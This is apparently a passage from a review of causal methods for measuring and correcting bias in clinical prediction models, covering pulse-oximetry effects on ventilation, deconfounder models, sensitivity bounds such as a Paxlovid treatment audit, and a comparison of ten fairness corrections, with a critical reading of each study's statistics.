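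A pulse oximeter estimates the oxygen in a patient's blood by shining light through the skin. It tends to read too high in people with dark skin, so doctors may not notice that a patient needs more oxygen. *Path-specific effects for pulse-oximetry guided decisions in critical care* investigates whether this error affects who gets invasive ventilation, in which a machine breathes for the patient through a tube, and for how long.

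The researchers divided the mediators into oxygen measurements, v, and other measurements taken after admission, w, such as laboratory results and breathing rate. They then compared the average outcome if every patient were Black with the average if only the oxygen measurements were those of White patients with the same other measurements. The second average is:

Σ E[outcome given Black, w, v, z] × P(v given White, w, z) × P(w given Black, z) × P(z)

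Here z stands for age, sex and health before intensive care. Subtracting this from the first average gives the effect that runs through oxygen measurements alone:

| Effect through oxygen measurements, Black compared with White patients | eICU (37,222 admissions) | MIMIC-IV (4,897 admissions) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of ventilation, percentage points | −0.21 (−0.23 to −0.19) | −0.46 (−0.56 to −0.36) |
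| Length of ventilation, hours | 2.3 (2.2 to 2.5) | 7.4 (6.9 to 7.9) |

The effect on who received ventilation was tiny. The researchers suggest that doctors may use enough other information to avoid being misled by the oximeter. The effect on how long ventilation lasted was larger, especially in MIMIC-IV. In both databases, Black patients spent longer on a ventilator when the oximeter showed 90% to 95% but overstated the true level by 10 to 20 points.

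The confidence intervals are surprisingly narrow, particularly for the smaller database. They may reflect the uncertainty in the average of the 500 resampled estimates rather than the spread of those estimates. If so, the correct intervals would be about 22 times as wide, and all four would include zero.

The study also does not isolate the oximeter's error. The oxygen measurements include the true level from arterial blood, so the effect combines faulty readings with real differences in patients' oxygen, which doctors should respond to. The analysis also assumes that nothing unrecorded affects both the oxygen measurements and the other measurements, but unrecorded lung disease could easily do so.

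Here too, the estimates depended on which mediators were included. When the researchers left out the other measurements, as some earlier studies had done, the estimated effect through oxygen tended to be larger and sometimes changed direction.

### When an algorithm draws the graph

Some developers use causal discovery algorithms, which infer a causal graph from associations in the data, instead of asking experts to draw one. *Auditing Path-Specific Fairness Across Causal Discovery Algorithms* (Nagesh, Khatibi and colleagues, 2026) tested how using these algorithms affects conclusions about fairness in records of 299 people with heart failure, with sex as the group variable and death as the outcome.

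A specialist helped the researchers draw a graph with 27 links between variables. Four algorithms found only 6 to 10 of these links. The researchers then split the difference in deaths between the sexes using the expert graph and the graph from one of the algorithms, Fast Causal Inference:

| | Expert graph | Algorithm's graph |
|---|---|---|
| Direct effect, percentage points | −6.9 | 3.2 |
| Indirect effect, percentage points | −4.5 | 5.0 |
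| Spurious effect | Small and negative | Small and negative |
| Contribution of ejection fraction, percentage points | 3.6 | 2.4 |

Ejection fraction, the share of blood that the heart's main chamber pumps out with each beat, was the only variable that was a mediator in both graphs. All the others were mediators in the expert graph but confounders in the algorithm's graph, so their contributions moved from the indirect effect to the spurious effect.

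The direct and indirect effects changed sign, but this is not evidence that the true conclusion reversed, because with the expert graph the standard deviation of each estimate was more than 39 percentage points, several times the size of the estimate. The effect of sex on survival in these patients can't be estimated reliably with either graph. The reclassification of the variables is clearer evidence that the choice of graph matters, because it changes which differences a developer would remove.

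Some of the algorithm's classifications are also implausible. Anaemia and smoking can hardly be ordinary confounders of the effect of sex, because sex is fixed long before either begins. They could be associated with sex because of how patients were selected for the study, but an expert would normally treat them as possible mediators.

The expert graph has its own problems. It relies on one specialist and published research, and some of its arrows form loops, which standard causal graphs do not allow. It also treats a lack of follow-up as a cause of death. In this dataset, follow-up time for patients who died runs from admission to death, so a short follow-up often results from dying early.

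## What can be done when care, or the reasons for it, went unrecorded?

Weighting and similar corrections need records of who received treatment and why. Suppose the hypothetical hospital records who received treatment but not who was severely ill. Group A again has 100 mild and 100 severe patients. The records show that doctors treated half of these 200 patients, and that 17.5% of the untreated and 7.5% of the treated patients died.

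The true explanation is that doctors mostly treated severe patients, and 27.5% of the group would have died without treatment. But the records would look the same if all 200 patients had been equally ill, doctors had chosen whom to treat at random, and the risk of death without treatment had been 17.5%. Records of two million patients would give more precise estimates of the two death rates but wouldn't show which explanation is true. *On Multi-Cause Causal Inference with Unobserved Confounding* (2019) makes the general point that when a confounder is hidden, the same data fit many contradictory causal explanations.

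The records still limit the untreated risk to between 8.75%, if none of the treated patients would have died without treatment, and 58.75%, if all of them would have. To narrow this range, researchers have to add an assumption. Some try to infer the missing variable from related information elsewhere in the records. Others leave it missing and calculate how much it could have changed the estimate.

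### Inferring illness from a pattern of treatments

The *deconfounder*, a method developed by Yixin Wang and David Blei of Columbia University, looks for traces of a hidden confounder in the treatments themselves. *Multiple Causes* (2019) explains it with an example about diet. A person's lifestyle affects body fat and also many food choices, so the foods that people tend to eat together carry information about lifestyle. In a hospital, severe illness might lead to ventilation, dialysis and drugs that raise blood pressure. The method works as follows:

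1. List the treatments (or other causes) that each patient had.
2. Fit a model with a hidden factor that explains why some treatments tend to occur together. Among patients with the same value of the factor, the treatments should be unrelated.
3. Estimate each patient's value of the factor, called the *substitute confounder*.
4. Adjust for the substitute confounder when estimating the effects of the treatments, as if it were in the records.

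Suppose that half of patients are severely ill, and that each of the three treatments goes to 80% of severe patients and 20% of mild ones. Any two treatments would then occur together in 34% of patients, compared with 25% if they were unrelated. From this excess, the model can work out how likely each patient is to be severely ill:

| Treatments received | Chance that the patient is severely ill |
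|---|---|
| None | 1.5% |
| One | 20% |
| Two | 80% |
| Three | 98.5% |

A confounder that affects only one treatment leaves no such trace. If doctors withheld dialysis from frail patients but otherwise treated them like everyone else, the method would miss frailty. Its users therefore have to assume there are no unobserved single-cause confounders.

*Comment* (2019), a response to the original paper, argues that this assumption is not enough, because the same treatments cannot be used both to measure the hidden confounder and to estimate their own effects. In the example above, every patient with an 80% chance of severe illness had exactly two treatments. Developers could compare one pair of treatments with another among these patients, but could not estimate their untreated risk, because none of them went untreated. A longer list of treatments would give a better estimate of severity, but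 even fewer severely ill patients would have received none of them.

*Counterexamples to "The Blessings of Multiple Causes" by Wang and Blei* (Ogburn and Shpitser, 2020) gives two simple cases in which the deconfounder fails to remove confounding. *Towards Clarifying the Theory of the Deconfounder* (Wang and Blei, 2020) replies that these cases violate the method's assumptions, and restates those assumptions more precisely. In an update, Ogburn and Shpitser agree that the assumptions in the reply are sufficient, but describe two of them as new.

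The dispute is therefore less about the mathematics than about whether real data ever meet the assumptions, which nobody can check from the data alone. *Multiple Causes* also describes a more modest use, which treats some causes as clues to the hidden confounder and estimates the effects of only the remaining causes.

### Deconfounders in health records

*Mitigating Health Disparities in EHR via Deconfounder* (Liu, Li and Yu, 2022) presents the first of two prediction models based on this idea, the Parity Medical Deconfounder (PriMeD), which is designed to predict equally well for different groups. It infers the hidden factor with a *variational autoencoder*, a pair of neural networks. One network compresses a patient's record into a short list of numbers, and the other is trained to rebuild the record from them. Both networks also receive the patient's group membership, so the numbers need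 to capture only what group membership does not explain. Training gives more weight to patients with rarer characteristics. A third network then predicts the outcome from the record, group membership and the inferred numbers.

The researchers tested PriMeD on deaths among patients in MIMIC-III, and on complications and long hospital stays after hip and knee replacements in a US surgical database. They compared it with an ordinary neural network and five existing fairness methods, of which FuCS was the most accurate. The gaps below are differences in AUROC between groups:

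| | Ordinary network | FuCS | PriMeD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths in MIMIC-III, AUROC | 0.698 | 0.694 | 0.701 |
| Gap between public and private insurance | 0.0157 | 0.0112 | 0.0112 |
| Gap between White and non-White patients | 0.0180 | 0.0150 | 0.0147 |
| Long stay after hip replacement, AUROC | 0.740 | 0.735 | 0.746 |
| Gap between White and non-White patients | 0.0087 | 0.0078 | 0.0072 |

PriMeD was slightly more accurate than the other methods and had smaller gaps than the ordinary network. The inferred numbers seem to have contributed, because the racial gap in a model for repeat knee operations rose from 0.0055 to 0.0085 when the researchers left them out. But these differences are tiny, and the paper gives no confidence intervals for them.

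A more basic problem is that PriMeD assumes the hidden factor is unrelated to group membership. The researchers give socioeconomic status as an example of such a factor, although it often differs by race. The assumption also excludes unrecorded care that depends on group membership, so the model would attribute the effect of that care to group membership. This error could be present even if gaps in AUROC were small.

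*A Counterfactual Fair Model for Longitudinal Electronic Health Records via Deconfounder* (Liu, Li and Yu, 2023) extended the approach to patients with several hospital visits. Its model, FLMD, infers a hidden factor for each visit by predicting what staff will record at the next one. It uses a separate small network for each recorded item, in line with the deconfounder's requirement that the items be unrelated once the hidden factor is known. The prediction network then trains on each patient twice, once with the true race or sex and once with it switched, and learns to predict the same outcome both times.

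This switch changes the entry for race or sex but leaves the rest of the record the same, including any test results or diagnoses that unequal care has already affected. It therefore discourages the network from using group membership directly, but does not remove its indirect effects.

The researchers compared FLMD with a transformer, a type of neural network, and with four other causal models. For long stays after hip replacement, FLMD's AUROC was 0.7254, compared with 0.7238 for the transformer, and the racial gap fell from 0.0015 to 0.0013. The paper multiplies these small gaps by 1,000 to make them easier to compare. The test set included about 9,600 hip patients, and with that many, chance alone would typically produce a gap of 0.007 or more even if the model worked equally well for both groups. For predicting procedures in MIMIC-III, the racial gap on a different measure of ranking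 fell from 0.0081 to 0.0061, with almost no change in accuracy.

The researchers also tested whether FLMD could find a hidden variable. They first altered the data to strengthen the effect of patients' financial dependency on both the records and the outcomes. They then removed that variable and tried to predict it from the factor FLMD inferred. The predictions were better when the factor contained more numbers. The test shows that FLMD can detect a strong hidden influence, but not that it finds the influences that matter in real records.

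### Generating a patient's counterpart in another group

Pfohl, Duan and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Fair Clinical Risk Prediction*, used a variational autoencoder for a different purpose, to try to make a model give the same prediction for a patient and for the person that patient would have been in another group, provided that both would have the same outcome. Since nobody can observe the second person, the autoencoder simulates them. It infers the patient's hidden background from the record, then rebuilds the record and outcome with a different group membership.

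The researchers trained the prediction model to minimise this quantity for each patient, added up over the patient's counterparts in other groups:

L(patient) + λ₁ × L(counterpart) + λ₂ × (difference between their predictions)²

L is prediction error, and λ₁ and λ₂ are weights. The model compares predictions on the log-odds scale, and the last term applies only if the patient and the counterpart have the same outcome.

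The data covered 129,633 adults who stayed in hospital at Stanford. Before the researchers added the last term, changing a Black patient's race to any other group lowered the predicted chance of a long stay on average, even when the outcome stayed the same. The penalty removed nearly all of this difference. With race as the group variable, it cost little accuracy for long stays but much more for deaths:

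| AUROC | Stay of seven days or more | Death in hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.851 | 0.893 |
| Trained with counterparts, no penalty | 0.843 | 0.859 |
| Strongest penalty | 0.843 | 0.800 |

These results show that a model can satisfy the criterion for counterparts generated by the autoencoder, but not that real patients would have had such records in another group. Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge that the autoencoder may differ arbitrarily from the process that produced the data, even if it reproduces the data perfectly. A model that passes their test could therefore be unfair to real patients. The autoencoder also uses recorded outcomes without correcting for unequal care, so if one group had longer stays because of poorer care, the counterparts in that group would too.

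### Using two kinds of clue to a patient's health

Some researchers infer a hidden variable to find biased diagnoses before anyone trains a model on them. In *Detecting clinician implicit biases in diagnoses using proximal causal inference*, Liu, Altman and Syrgkanis try to separate two reasons why a group might have more diagnoses of a disease: its members may be less healthy, or clinicians may judge equally healthy people differently. They treat true health as a mediator between group membership and diagnosis, and the difference in clinicians' judgment as a direct effect of group membership. Since true health is hidden, the method relies on two sets of *proxies*, measurements that partly reflect it.

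An example shows why one set is not enough. Suppose that each extra point on a scale of true illness raises the chance of diagnosis by 10 percentage points, and that one group is 2 points sicker. That group will have 20 percentage points more diagnoses even without bias. But if illness is measured by a blood test, and half of the test's variation within each group is random error, an ordinary regression will estimate an effect of only 5 percentage points per point of illness. Adjusting for the test will then account for only 10 points of the gap, and the other 10 will be mistaken for bias.

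A second measurement of illness can correct for the blood test's random error if its own errors are unrelated to the test's. Patients' answers to a questionnaire about pain, for example, may also reflect illness. The part of the blood test result that the questionnaire predicts reflects illness but not the test's random error. Using only that part gives the correct effect of 10 percentage points per point of illness, and the apparent bias disappears.

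The two sets must meet different conditions. Group membership must affect the blood test only through true health, but clinicians may use the test. Clinicians must not use the questionnaire answers to make the diagnosis, but group membership may affect those answers directly. The method also assumes that the effects of the proxies and of group membership are linear. The researchers provide statistical tests that can detect some violations of these conditions.

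In partly simulated data with a true bias of 0.5, the method gave estimates of 0.54 and 0.53, while ordinary regression on the available variables gave 1.10 and 1.39. This is a large improvement, but the data followed the linear equations that the method assumes, and its estimates missed the true value by more than their reported margins of error of 0.003.

The method was harder to apply to real data. The researchers tried it on 102 pairs of patient characteristics and diagnoses in UK Biobank, using blood tests and other measurements as one set of proxies and survey answers as the other. The original sets failed the tests, so the researchers used an algorithm to search for subsets that would pass, and it found them for 34 pairs. Passing the tests is less reassuring here because the researchers used the same patients to select the proxies and to estimate the bias. They describe the results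 as a demonstration of the method rather than evidence about UK healthcare.

One analysis estimated that bias reduced clinicians' likelihood of diagnosing heart disease in women by 0.19. The method defines this as a difference in probability, so it would mean 19 percentage points, although only 10.7% of all participants had heart disease. The estimate also shrank considerably when the researchers removed a small number of influential patients, who were more likely than others to have low incomes, disabilities and depression.

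The hidden-mediator method also estimated that clinicians were biased towards diagnosing kidney disease in Black patients, by 0.14. This surprised the researchers, because the old race-based kidney equation should have made that diagnosis less likely. More frequent testing could explain the result, and the hidden Markov model described earlier also suggested that non-White participants were tested more often. The hidden-mediator method would count the extra diagnoses from such tests as bias, whatever the reason for testing.

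### Limiting what a hidden factor could do

The alternative to inferring a missing variable is *sensitivity analysis*, which recalculates the answer under different assumptions about how strongly the variable affected treatment. *Learning Risk Scores Robust to Unobserved Confounders* (Edmonds, Ye and colleagues, 2026) builds on a common version, in which a parameter Γ (gamma) limits how far each patient's true odds of going untreated can differ from the odds estimated from the records. Setting Γ to 2 allows the true odds to be anywhere from half to twice the estimated odds, while setting it to 1 means assuming that nothing unrecorded affected treatment.

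This limit also restricts the weights used in inverse-propensity weighting. If w is the weight that the records suggest, the true weight must lie between:

1 + (w − 1) ÷ Γ and 1 + (w − 1) × Γ

In the hypothetical hospital with severity unrecorded, every untreated patient in group A has a weight of 2, because doctors treated half of the group. If Γ is 2, each true weight lies between 1.5 and 3. The highest possible untreated risk comes from giving a weight of 3 to the patients who died and a lower one to the survivors, so that the weights still add up to 200 patients. The lowest comes from doing the reverse. The true untreated risk is 27.5% in both groups, and the possible ranges are:

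| Γ | Untreated risk, group A | Untreated risk, group B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.5% | 23.9% |
| 2 | 13.1% to 26.3% | 20.3% to 31.1% |
| 3 | 11.7% to 35.0% | 19.1% to 38.3% |
| No limit | 8.8% to 58.8% | 16.8% to 46.8% |

When Γ is 1, group B appears to be at higher risk. The ranges begin to overlap when Γ reaches about 1.5, so an auditor who thinks a hidden factor could be that strong should not conclude that the groups differ. The ranges are reliable only if the limit on Γ is high enough, and at 2 the range for group A still excludes the true risk.

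### An audit of COVID-19 treatment

In *Auditing Fairness under Unobserved Confounding*, Byun, Sam and colleagues (2024) used this approach to ask whether patients who would die without Paxlovid, an antiviral drug for people at high risk from COVID-19, were equally likely to receive it in each racial group. Doctors may have known things about these patients that the records omit.

Nobody could get Paxlovid before its authorisation in December 2021, so the researchers used deaths before that date to estimate how risky the disease was without the drug for patients with given characteristics. Sometimes this is enough to give a useful range for the treatment rate among patients who need the drug, without assuming any limit on the hidden factor. Byun and colleagues give the example of 100 patients, 90 of whom would die without treatment. If doctors treat 50, they must treat at least 40 of the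 90, because only ten patients would survive without treatment. The treatment rate among those who need it is therefore between 44% and 56%.

This did not work for Paxlovid because deaths were too rare. Of every 1,000 White patients in the study, about 12 would have died without the drug, and 127 received it. Those 127 could have included all 12 or none of them. The researchers therefore had to add a limit, γ, on how much the chance of treatment could differ between patients with the same recorded characteristics who would die without the drug and those who would survive without it.

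The data covered 87,584 patients from before the drug was available and 77,412 from afterwards, all of whom met the criteria for it. The recorded characteristics were age, diabetes, obesity and four heart, lung or circulatory conditions. Overall, 12.7% of White, 8.1% of Black and 15.7% of Asian patients received Paxlovid, although Black patients had the highest death rate before it was available. A simplified calculation from these overall rates, which ignores the recorded characteristics and sampling error, shows how the limit affects the comparison:

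| γ | White patients who needed the drug and got it | Black patients who needed the drug and got it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.7% | 8.1% |
| 1.11 | 11.5% to 14.1% | 7.3% to 9.0% |
| 1.26 | 10.1% to 16.0% | 6.4% to 10.1% |

The ranges in this calculation meet at 1.26. After accounting for recorded characteristics and sampling error, Byun and colleagues could rule out equal treatment of Black and White patients up to a limit of 1.11, and of Black and Asian patients up to a limit of 1.21.

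To judge whether a hidden factor could be that strong, they measured the influence of diabetes, which raises the risk of severe COVID-19. They compared each patient's predicted chance of treatment with and without diabetes, and found that diabetes changed it by a factor of at most 1.09. A hidden factor would have to be slightly stronger than diabetes to explain the gap between Black and White patients, and considerably stronger to explain the gap between Black and Asian patients.

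The margin is small for Black and White patients. Hidden factors can also combine, so two that each changed the chance of treatment by a factor of 1.06 could together change it by a factor of more than 1.11. The records left out vaccination and how soon patients sought help, and either could plausibly matter more than diabetes. The researchers did not report the same comparison for age, which may be a more demanding benchmark.

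In another respect, the result is stronger than it looks, because the two ranges meet only if the hidden factor affects treatment in opposite ways in the two groups. Doctors would have to favour White patients who would survive anyway and Black patients who would die. If doctors gave the drug more often to sicker patients in every group, the treatment rates among those who needed it would rise in both groups and the gap would remain. Opposite patterns are possible, for example if healthy White patients often asked for the drug while Black patients mostly sought help when very ill, but that would also be an inequality in access.

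The audit therefore provides reasonable evidence that Black patients who needed Paxlovid were less likely to get it. It does not show whether the cause was doctors, pharmacies, patients' preferences or differences between hospitals. The study used real clinical records to audit treatment decisions, but it did not correct a prediction model.

### Risk scores that allow for uncertain weights

Edmonds and colleagues use sensitivity analysis to build a model rather than audit one. Their aim is a score for untreated risk that remains accurate even if a hidden factor influenced treatment. Instead of choosing one weight for each untreated person, they consider every set of weights that meets four conditions:

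- The weights add up to the whole population.
- The weighted people resemble the whole population in their recorded characteristics.
- Each weight is within the limit set by Γ.
- Past decision makers used their extra knowledge to direct treatment towards people at higher risk, at least on average.

The method then looks for the score that performs best under the least favourable weights:

maximise over scores: minimum over allowed weights of Σ weight × log P(recorded outcome given x)

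The sum covers only untreated people. It is like a game in which an opponent sees the score and chooses the weights that make it fit worst. If a score does well only when untreated survivors are typical of everyone, the opponent will make it fit badly by giving more weight to the people who died.

The tests used simulated treatment decisions, not clinical ones, in 15 public datasets on subjects such as wine quality, spam email and credit card defaults. The researchers made treatment depend on the outcome itself, then hid the outcome for everyone treated. The table shows calibration error, the average difference between predicted risks and actual rates. The first column is the ratio between the odds of going untreated for people with good outcomes and for otherwise similar people with bad ones. The researchers set the new method's limit to this ratio, except in the first row, where they set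 it to 2.7.

| Strength of the hidden factor | Ordinary weighting | Doubly robust | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (none) | 0.061 | 0.066 | 0.074 |
| 7 | 0.146 | 0.139 | 0.121 |
| 20 | 0.201 | 0.187 | 0.145 |
| 55 | 0.253 | 0.235 | 0.167 |

The new method reduced calibration error by up to 28.9% compared with doubly robust estimation, and by up to 9.8% compared with an existing robust method that lacked the second and fourth conditions. The 28.9% reduction comes from the last row, where the hidden factor was so strong that the new scores were barely better than predicting a 50% risk for everyone, and the doubly robust scores were worse than that prediction. The reduction was 13% in the second row, which is more relevant to practice. When there was no hidden factor, the new method did worse than ordinary weighting because it still allowed for one.

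The condition about past decision makers is the hardest to accept where care was unequal. If doctors overlooked signs of illness in one group, their extra knowledge did not help them treat the people who needed it. In a further simulation, Edmonds and colleagues reversed the hidden factor so that treatment went to people at lower risk. The new method's calibration error was then 0.149, compared with 0.119 for doubly robust estimation. They suggest dropping the condition in such cases, but a developer would have to know that theirs was one. The researchers also did not compare results between groups, so we cannot tell from their experiments whether the scores are fairer.

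### What users have to believe

A developer who relies on an inferred variable assumes that the hidden factor affected several recorded variables, and that the model found that factor rather than another that fits the records equally well. For the autoencoders, the developer also assumes that the factor is unrelated to group membership. Better predictions do not confirm these assumptions, because a compressed summary of a record can improve predictions without representing a confounder. The hidden-mediator method depends instead on correctly sorting measurements into those clinicians used and those they did not, which clinicians can help with.

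Bounds require only the assumption that the hidden factor was no stronger than a stated limit. That assumption is easier to debate, because a doctor who took part in the decisions can say whether an unrecorded sign mattered more than diabetes. Bounds give a range instead of a single answer, and the range may be too wide to guide treatment. For a model that will influence care, though, a wide range that includes the truth is safer than a precise estimate based on a factor nobody can verify.

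Neither form of bounding works if the treatment went unrecorded, because developers then cannot tell which patients to weight. The Paxlovid audit suggests a partial solution, which is to fit the model to patients from before the treatment existed. Such a model estimates risk without the treatment, even if nobody recorded who received it later. This approach requires the disease and the rest of care to have stayed much the same, which is doubtful for COVID-19 because new variants and vaccines changed the risk of death. It also works only for new treatments. Nursing and monitoring have no starting date, so the only reliable remedy is to record them.

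## Do the corrections make predictions fairer?

When researchers report that a correction made a model fairer, they may be making any of four claims:

| Claim | How researchers test it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The correction reduces bias in simulated data | They compare predictions with a truth they built into the data | Real patients may differ from simulated ones |
| Predictions are better calibrated to an estimated counterfactual | They compare predictions with estimates of what would have happened under different care | The estimates can share the correction's assumptions |
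| Group membership has smaller causal effects on the predictions | They estimate direct, indirect and spurious effects before and after the correction | The effects depend on the causal graph, and a useless model can have none |
| Patients get better care or health | They follow patients after clinicians start using the corrected model | Such studies are slow and rare |

The kidney disease correction reduced underprediction in simulations, and its predictions matched outcomes that the correction itself had partly imputed, but neither result shows that using it would keep anyone healthier. Kashyap and colleagues ran the broadest test of whether corrections reduce causal effects in predictions, applying ten corrections to models for four diseases.

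### Four models before correction

Three of the models used the records of a large urban medical centre with about 5.3 million patients. The schizophrenia model used insurance claims from Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people on low incomes, covering 25 million people in 11 states. Kashyap and colleagues chose diseases with known disparities:

| Disease | Patients | Groups compared | Known disparity |
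|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack | People with ischaemic heart disease | Women and men | Doctors underdiagnose women |
| Lupus | People with a symptom of lupus or a drug for one | Women and men | Doctors are less likely to diagnose men who have the same symptoms |
| Type 2 diabetes | People at raised risk | White and Black patients | Some risk calculators seem to underestimate risk in Black patients |
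| Schizophrenia | People with a diagnosis of psychosis | White and Black patients | Doctors overdiagnose Black patients |

For heart attack, lupus and diabetes, the researchers used a foundation model, a large neural network trained to predict the next entry in a patient's record. It condensed each patient's history into 768 numbers. A logistic regression then combined these numbers with the patient's race, gender and frequency of health visits to predict the disease. For schizophrenia, they trained a separate neural network on 1,570 features.

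They estimated the effects of group membership on recorded diagnoses, then on the models' predictions. For the predictions, they flagged everyone whose prediction was above a cut-off chosen to balance sensitivity against false alarms. A positive direct effect means that being male, or being Black, raised the chance of a diagnosis or a flag.

| Percentage points | Direct, diagnoses | Direct, model | Indirect, diagnoses | Indirect, model | Spurious, diagnoses | Spurious, model |
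|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack | 0.3 | 7.3 | 0.8 | 15.3 | −0.1 | −0.5 |
| Lupus | −0.2 | −3.8 | 0.0 | −1.2 | 0.0 | −0.2 |
| Diabetes | 1.4 | 3.3 | 0.5 | 5.9 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Schizophrenia | 1.8 | 12.0 | 1.7 | 1.5 | −1.6 | −6.9 |

The direct effect was between 2.4 and 24 times as large in the models as in the diagnoses. Kashyap and colleagues conclude that models trained without fairness constraints introduce unfairness of their own. But they compared rare diagnoses with much more common flags, and that difference in frequency alone can make an effect look larger.

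Suppose that a patient's risk of a heart attack is 0.5%, 1% or 2%, depending only on medical history. Among women, 50% have the lowest risk, 30% the middle risk and 20% the highest. Among men, the shares are 40%, 30% and 30%. On average, 0.95% of women and 1.1% of men will have a heart attack, a gap of 0.15 points. A perfectly accurate model that flags everyone with a 2% risk will flag 20% of women and 30% of men, a gap of 10 points. The second gap is 67 times as large as the first, although the model has added no bias. Comparing diagnoses with average predicted risks would have avoided this problem, as long as the predicted risks were well calibrated.

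### What each correction achieved

Five of the ten corrections were causal. One resampled from a fairer distribution, and the other four added path-specific penalties on the direct effect, the indirect effect, the spurious effect or all three. Three more corrections changed only which features the model used. One left out race and gender, another left out the features that differed most between groups ("unbiased" selection), and the third chose features by weighing their predictive value against how much they differed between groups (greedy selection). The last two were established non-causal methods, one that rewrites patients' data to hide their group membership and one that penalises differences in error rates between groups.

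These were the AUROCs:

| Model | Heart attack | Lupus | Diabetes | Schizophrenia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.812 | 0.625 | 0.723 | 0.759 |
| Resampling | 0.808 | 0.699 | 0.743 | 0.732 |
| Penalty on all three effects | 0.663 | 0.654 | 0.689 | 0.739 |
| Penalty on direct effect | 0.674 | 0.511 | 0.675 | 0.752 |
| Penalty on indirect effect | 0.665 | 0.601 | 0.658 | 0.755 |
| Penalty on spurious effect | 0.673 | 0.545 | 0.518 | 0.755 |
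| Greedy selection | 0.757 | 0.577 | 0.682 | 0.758 |
| "Unbiased" selection | 0.695 | 0.680 | 0.641 | 0.698 |
| No race or gender | 0.814 | 0.726 | 0.722 | 0.756 |
| Hidden group membership | 0.501 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.515 |
| Penalty on error-rate gaps | 0.479 | 0.618 | 0.492 | 0.431 |

The next table gives the direct, indirect and spurious effects that remained, in that order and in percentage points:

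| Model | Heart attack | Lupus | Diabetes | Schizophrenia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 7.3, 15.3, −0.5 | −3.8, −1.2, −0.2 | 3.3, 5.9, 0.3 | 12.0, 1.5, −6.9 |
| Resampling | 0.7, 10.7, −0.2 | −2.2, −0.8, 0.1 | 2.0, 4.1, 0.5 | 0.8, −1.0, −6.1 |
| Penalty on all three effects | −3.2, 2.9, −0.7 | −0.2, −0.2, −0.1 | −1.1, 0.9, 0.2 | −0.3, 5.5, −6.6 |
| Penalty on direct effect | −2.8, 0.5, −1.2 | −0.2, 0.1, −0.3 | 0.1, −0.5, 0.0 | −0.2, −2.7, −8.2 |
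| Penalty on indirect effect | 0.5, 3.9, −0.5 | −2.6, 0.2, 0.1 | 2.1, 1.4, −0.7 | 17.7, 2.5, −5.1 |
| Penalty on spurious effect | −1.1, 0.5, −1.0 | 2.6, −0.7, 0.1 | 0.0, 0.0, 0.0 | 19.4, 1.5, −5.4 |
| Greedy selection | −0.5, 7.4, −1.3 | −0.7, −0.8, −0.1 | −1.0, 1.8, −0.2 | −0.4, 4.0, −6.3 |
| "Unbiased" selection | −0.6, 2.7, −1.0 | −0.9, −0.8, 0.0 | 0.0, 1.4, −0.1 | 0.7, 1.5, −4.2 |
| No race or gender | 5.8, 14.9, −0.5 | −8.9, 1.0, −0.2 | 4.7, 4.9, 0.5 | 1.4, 3.7, −6.6 |
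| Hidden group membership | 0.0, 0.0, 0.0 | 0.0, 0.0, 0.0 | 0.0, 0.0, 0.0 | 0.4, 1.2, −3.1 |
| Penalty on error-rate gaps | −0.3, −0.3, 0.3 | 0.2, −0.1, −0.1 | 0.2, −0.1, 0.0 | −0.9, 1.2, −0.2 |

No correction was best for every disease. For heart attacks, resampling nearly removed the direct effect with almost no loss of AUROC, but left most of the indirect effect. "Unbiased" selection reduced the indirect effect much further, but lowered AUROC by 0.12. For diabetes, the penalty on all three effects left little of each, while resampling ranked patients better but left more than half of each of the direct and indirect effects.

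Simple feature selection sometimes matched the causal methods. In the schizophrenia model, greedy selection removed the direct effect and kept the AUROC at 0.758. The penalty designed to remove that effect did no better. Kashyap and colleagues suggest that a model can do without its most unequal features because the remaining ones still reveal the same patterns of health.

The lupus results are too uncertain to rank the methods. The uncorrected model's AUROC had a confidence interval of 0.57 to 0.68, which includes the estimates for four of the corrected models. Penalising only the direct effect reduced the AUROC almost to chance, but penalising all three effects did not, which suggests that training was unstable.

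Removing one effect could also enlarge another. In the schizophrenia model, penalising the spurious effect raised the direct effect from 12.0 to 19.4 points. Hiding group membership removed nearly all the effects for three diseases, but the resulting models were useless because they ranked patients no better than chance.

### How reliable are these effects?

The models without race or gender provide a check on the estimates. Because a patient's group is not an input to these models, changing it while holding their inputs fixed cannot change the prediction, so the direct effect must be zero. Yet the estimates were 5.8 points for heart attack, −8.9 for lupus, 4.7 for diabetes and 1.4 for schizophrenia, and only the confidence interval for schizophrenia included zero.

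This probably happened because the researchers estimated the effects using only the features that best predicted the outcome, so anything the model learned from the other features could look like a direct effect. These errors are as large as many of the differences between corrections. The estimates could therefore show a direct effect of 2 points where there is none, or miss a substantial one.

Selecting features usually helped in the simulations, but not always. With 750 features and 100,000 patients, it reduced the average error in the direct effect from 32% to 11%. With 1,250 features, it raised the error from 10% to 32%.

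*Causal Machine Learning Is Not a Panacea* (Tjandra, Chang and colleagues, 2026) recommends checking causal methods on cases where the true effect is zero, because health records never contain a true effect to compare with an estimate. It also recommends treating causal results from these records as hypotheses to test in trials or against known biology.

The direction of the indirect effects is also unclear. According to Kashyap and colleagues' formula, a positive value means that records typical of women, or of White patients, raise the predicted risk. But they calculate the total effect by adding the direct and indirect effects, which is correct only if a positive value means the opposite. That opposite meaning fits the heart attack model, which flagged men more often. If it also applies to diabetes, records typical of Black patients raised the predicted risk, whereas Kashyap and colleagues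 conclude that they lowered it.

### Visits and diagnoses

Kashyap and colleagues treat visit frequency as a confounder, although it may partly be a mediator. This matters most for schizophrenia, where the spurious effect was −6.9 points and none of the corrections that still ranked patients well could remove it. That effect combines gender with ten measures of healthcare use, so part of it may be an indirect effect of race rather than a spurious one.

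The classification can distort the direct effect too. Suppose people see a doctor more often when they are ill, but one group has trouble getting appointments. Among people with the same number of visits, that group will tend to be sicker. If the records do not fully capture the difference in illness, comparing people with equal visits will make group membership appear to raise the risk. Visits are then a collider, since both illness and group membership affect them.

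The researchers could test this by repeating the analysis with visits as a mediator. In the heart failure study by Nagesh and colleagues, moving variables between these categories also changed the apparent tradeoff between fairness and accuracy. For the spurious effect, a ratio comparing the gain in fairness with the loss of accuracy went from positive to strongly negative, although the estimates were very uncertain.

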